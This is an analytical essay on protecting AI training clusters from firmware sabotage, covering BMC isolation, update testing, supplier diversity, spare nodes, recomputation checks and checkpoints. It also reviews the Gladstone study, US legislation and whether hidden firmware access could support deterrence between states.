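A closed perimeter also does little about an intruder who is already inside. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that training clusters carry an extremely high volume of internal traffic, which defences at the edge of the network do not monitor. The owner can configure the management switches so that each BMC can communicate only with the management servers. An intruder in one BMC then cannot attack the others over the management network, although one who took over a management server could still reach them all.

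If the maker allows it, the owner should also turn off the host's password-free channel to the BMC. Monitoring programs on the host then lose some sensor readings, and the owner has to install BMC updates over the management network. A strict IOMMU limits what a malicious adapter can do to the host's memory but reduces speed somewhat.

None of this stops malicious firmware that acts without a message from outside. An attacker could have set it to act on a certain date, or after the GPUs had run at full load for several weeks. On an isolated cluster, though, the attacker could not learn whether it had worked or tell it to stop.

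### Holding updates back

A state can reduce the risk of installing a malicious update by waiting before it installs any new firmware. Its engineers could compare the update file with other customers' copies, scan the changes with AI, and run the new firmware on a few test nodes. They could then install it on 125 nodes, or 1 percent of the cluster, and watch those for several weeks before updating the rest. They need to decide whether to accept the update before installing it on a device, since working anti-rollback will block a return to the older version.

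Waiting makes accidental flaws more dangerous. An owner who waited four months to install AMI's March 2025 patch would still have been vulnerable when CISA confirmed attacks in June. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) report in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that the average time between a flaw's publication and the first attack has fallen sharply since 2018. Isolation eases this conflict but does not remove it, since an owner whose BMCs are hard to reach can more safely wait longer. A sensible compromise would be to install fixes for serious, reachable flaws quickly and delay everything else.

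Tests can also miss sabotage code that stays inactive until a trigger condition is met. Engineers can set the clocks forward on the test nodes to expose code triggered by a date, but they cannot try every condition a saboteur might have chosen.

### Mixed suppliers and spare nodes

Whether buying from two suppliers is safer than buying from one depends on how the owner combines them. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised.

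| Purchase | Chance that all nodes are affected | Chance that at least half are affected |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% | 10% |
| Two suppliers, half each | 1% | 19% |

A state that mainly wants some of its computing power to survive should prefer to split the cluster between two suppliers. A training job that runs across both halves is more exposed than it would be with one supplier, because trouble in either half can stop it. For the job to benefit from the split, the owner would have to be able to run it on one half alone.

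Encryption devices are different because the owner can put one behind another. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors from different suppliers on each link between sites, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. For other components, they ask for a variety of suppliers only "where feasible". In its explanation of the underlying rule, which the draft reproduces, NIST warns that variety adds complexity and can lead to mistakes.

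Two brands of server may also share the same ASPEED chip and much of the same BMC software, which makes them less independent than they look. If they share few firmware images, the state has nearly twice as much firmware to inspect.

Spare nodes help most when they are kept switched off and without the latest updates. A malicious update would then not reach them, but an implant present on delivery could also be in the spares. Keeping 5 percent in reserve means buying 625 extra nodes with 5,000 idle GPUs. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends larger-scale redundancy through additional data centres. On servers with plug-in BMCs, spare BMC modules would be a much cheaper precaution.

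### Repeating part of the work

An owner can also check the results of a training run, whatever the firmware contains. A program saves the inputs that a randomly chosen GPU received for one training step, repeats the calculation on different hardware and compares the answers. The answers will rarely match exactly, because different chips round and add numbers in different ways. The comparison therefore has to allow for small differences, and it would miss an error smaller than that allowance.

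If a fraction q of all the GPUs' calculations are wrong, the chance that m random checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

Suppose one of the 100,000 GPUs always calculates wrongly, so that q is 1 in 100,000. About 300,000 checks would then give a 95 percent chance of catching it. An owner who repeats 1 percent of the work makes 1,000 checks per step and, at ten seconds per step, reaches 300,000 checks in 50 minutes. If the GPU calculates wrongly in only one step in a thousand, reaching the same 95 percent chance takes about 35 days.

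Repeating 1 percent of the work would occupy about 1,000 GPUs of similar speed, and the saved inputs need storage. Using another company's chips also requires adapting the training software. Repeating the work on identical GPUs is simpler, but if they all carry the same malicious firmware, they may all give the same wrong answer.

Guo and Tomlinson describe related defences against silent data corruption, which they treat as an accident caused by defective chips. Google, for example, combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Guo and Tomlinson also describe dynamic replay, which recalculates only the part of a training step that a fault has corrupted. An owner who already uses dynamic replay to repair training steps would have much of the software needed for random checks.

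The table compares the measures by threat. The ratings are judgements.

| Measure | Intruder using a flaw | Malicious update | Implant present on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated management network | Strong against outsiders, weaker against insiders | Blocks remote installation, but not a file the owner carries in | Blocks outside commands, but not code that acts by itself |
| No host-to-BMC commands | Closes a common route from the host | Little effect | Little effect |
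| Updates held and tested | Harmful if it delays a needed fix | Useful unless the code waits | None |
| Mixed suppliers | Limits how many nodes one flaw affects | Limits how many nodes one update affects | Limits how many nodes one supplier can affect |
| Spare nodes, switched off | Speeds up recovery | Strong, if the spares missed the update | Weak, if the spares contain the implant |
| Repeated calculations | Can reveal wrong results | Can reveal wrong results | Can reveal wrong results, if the second hardware is clean |

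### An outage or a spoiled model

If malicious firmware stopped a training run, operators would notice within minutes and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, a sudden stop wastes half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

Silent corruption can waste far more, because all work after the first harmful error is suspect. If three weeks pass before anyone notices, the owner has to return to a checkpoint from before that error and repeat about 50 million GPU-hours of work, a thousand times as much.

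This works only if the owner kept a checkpoint that old. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 14 terabytes, including the extra values that training needs. Saving one a week for three months would fill less than 200 terabytes, which is cheap compared with the cluster. The owner should keep these copies where the cluster cannot change them, since an implant that erases disks, as iLOBleed did, could also erase the checkpoints.

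How soon anyone notices depends on the size of the errors. Large ones usually show up within minutes or hours in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Small ones may do no harm, or may produce a model slightly worse than its developers expected. The developers would probably blame the data or the training method first.

An outage becomes much more serious if the servers cannot restart. Technicians could repair some of them by writing genuine firmware to the flash chips. At two hours a node, 50 technicians would need more than twelve weeks to repair 12,500 nodes. Rewriting the chips would not fix parts that the malicious firmware had physically damaged. Replacing thousands of AI servers might take from several months to more than a year, depending on how many orders the makers already have. If the supplier's government was behind the sabotage, it could also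 refuse an export licence for the replacements.

### The Gladstone study

Many people suspect that China has prepared sabotage of this kind against American data centres, but there is little public evidence. The best-known case for this suspicion is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025), which argues that Chinese-made parts, especially electrical transformers, could give China a way to sabotage American AI projects. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. For the study, they interviewed over 100 specialists and visited a large data centre with former special forces soldiers.

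The claim about BMCs differs because ASPEED is Taiwanese. Harris and Harris call BMCs a "soft underbelly" of AI servers, point to ASPEED's market share, and say its chips are in every NVIDIA DGX server. They expect that China is already targeting the company.

ASPEED's market share and the BMC's powers over its server are well documented, but the expectation about China is an inference. The readable part of Harris and Harris's passage on BMCs does not identify any compromised chip or any attempt to infiltrate ASPEED. They redacted much of their account of what an intruder could do, which is based on a private communication with one person, Seth Demsey. Readers cannot judge the redacted material, so the study is much stronger evidence that ASPEED would be a valuable target than that anyone has compromised it.

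The public replies did not address BMCs. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI as saying that claims about its security "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that American AI companies' defences were no match for Chinese attackers. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* reports that Elon Musk's xAI answered questions about Chinese transformers with "Legacy Media Lies".

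Harris and Harris recommend replacing ASPEED's chips with a securely sourced alternative that is simple enough to audit, with governments guaranteeing purchases to create demand. They also want more varied suppliers, including for firmware. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* advises governments to map their dependence on Chinese components and then reduce it. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that only control of the whole supply chain, from mining to installation, would guarantee safety. Probably no country could meet that standard today, so it does not help an importer choose among imperfect measures.

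### American rules since the study

Congress has since ordered several pieces of work on AI security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department buys, and then to impose its requirements on contractors. The framework must cover tampering and supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, although the Secretary must also weigh the downside of slowing AI development.

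Section 1513 covers "all associated components" of an AI system but does not mention firmware or BMCs. Its examples are source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software. The department could include firmware under supply-chain risk or largely ignore it.

Progress is hard to judge from outside. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the law requires a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework. After that date, the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* argued that what the framework would do mattered more than the report. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* says that section 1512 of the same act required a review, due on 31 August, of how the department secures its AI. Legis1 reports that section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by other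 states, which includes addressing weaknesses in the supply chain.

NIST's draft of July 2026 is more specific about firmware. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware integrity "among the most significant" for AI data centres and cover BMCs, GPUs, network cards and storage controllers, but they leave full treatment of the supply chain to separate work. NIST (2026) also gave the subject its own session at a workshop that month. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that private companies do not have to follow the draft, although NIST's recommendations often become contract requirements later. The firm adds that US agencies are banning some foreign-made data-centre equipment. Such a ban removes one source of implants, but the owner still has to trust the remaining suppliers' firmware.

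### Would hidden access deter anyone?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival alone build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Each state can threaten to sabotage the other's project, which should discourage both from racing ahead. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to nuclear deterrence.

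Their possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and wider conflict. Covert sabotage includes degrading a training run or making GPUs fail more often, and malicious firmware could do both.

Firmware that nobody can verify makes such a threat more believable in some ways. A few suppliers provide the same firmware images for nearly every large cluster, so one hidden capability could affect many projects. The capability could remain after the operating system is replaced, and the owner of an NVIDIA cluster could not install other GPU firmware even after finding it. The owner also cannot prove that the threat is a bluff. But suspicion of NVIDIA's H20 only turned Chinese officials against that chip, and China did not slow its AI projects.

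Yet the access may work only once. If a state used it openly, other owners would search for the same code, isolate their clusters or change suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge, but a state would struggle to demonstrate a firmware implant without helping its rival find it.

Isolation weakens the threat further. Deterrence requires the rival to believe that sabotage will follow if it continues and will not follow if it stops. The attacker cannot send new instructions to an isolated implant, so the implant might sabotage a project whose government had already agreed to slow down.

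The effect of sabotage is also uncertain. Nobody can be sure that a small error will ruin a model, and an outage may destroy only an hour's work. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training as useful cover for a saboteur. That cover helps to delay a rival secretly but weakens deterrence, since a government that mistakes sabotage for a bad power supply won't see it as a warning. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a government that expects sabotage might blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate.

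If the sabotage depended on the maker's signature, discovery could destroy the maker's foreign sales, so the United States would be risking the exports of NVIDIA and its other hardware companies. An intelligence service that exploited an accidental flaw in another country's product would have less to lose.

The threat is also unequal because the United States has legal power over most of the companies that sign AI server firmware, and China does not. China could look for flaws in the same products, target suppliers such as ASPEED, or use parts it makes itself, but it would have to work harder. A smaller importer might have no comparable access to American clusters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a stable arrangement needs both sides to have enough visibility into each other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. It is not clear that firmware gives both sides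 that visibility or that ability.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour understandings between states not to fortify their data centres. On this view, an isolated cluster with well-tested firmware could make a physical attack more likely. Few governments would leave their servers vulnerable to avoid that, because the same weaknesses would let a rival steal the model.

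Unverifiable firmware therefore seems more useful for secretly delaying a weaker state's project than for deterring a great power. A state that imports its servers has good reason to fear such firmware, particularly if it depends on the same country for replacements. Between the United States and China, unverifiable firmware probably increases suspicion more than it improves stability.
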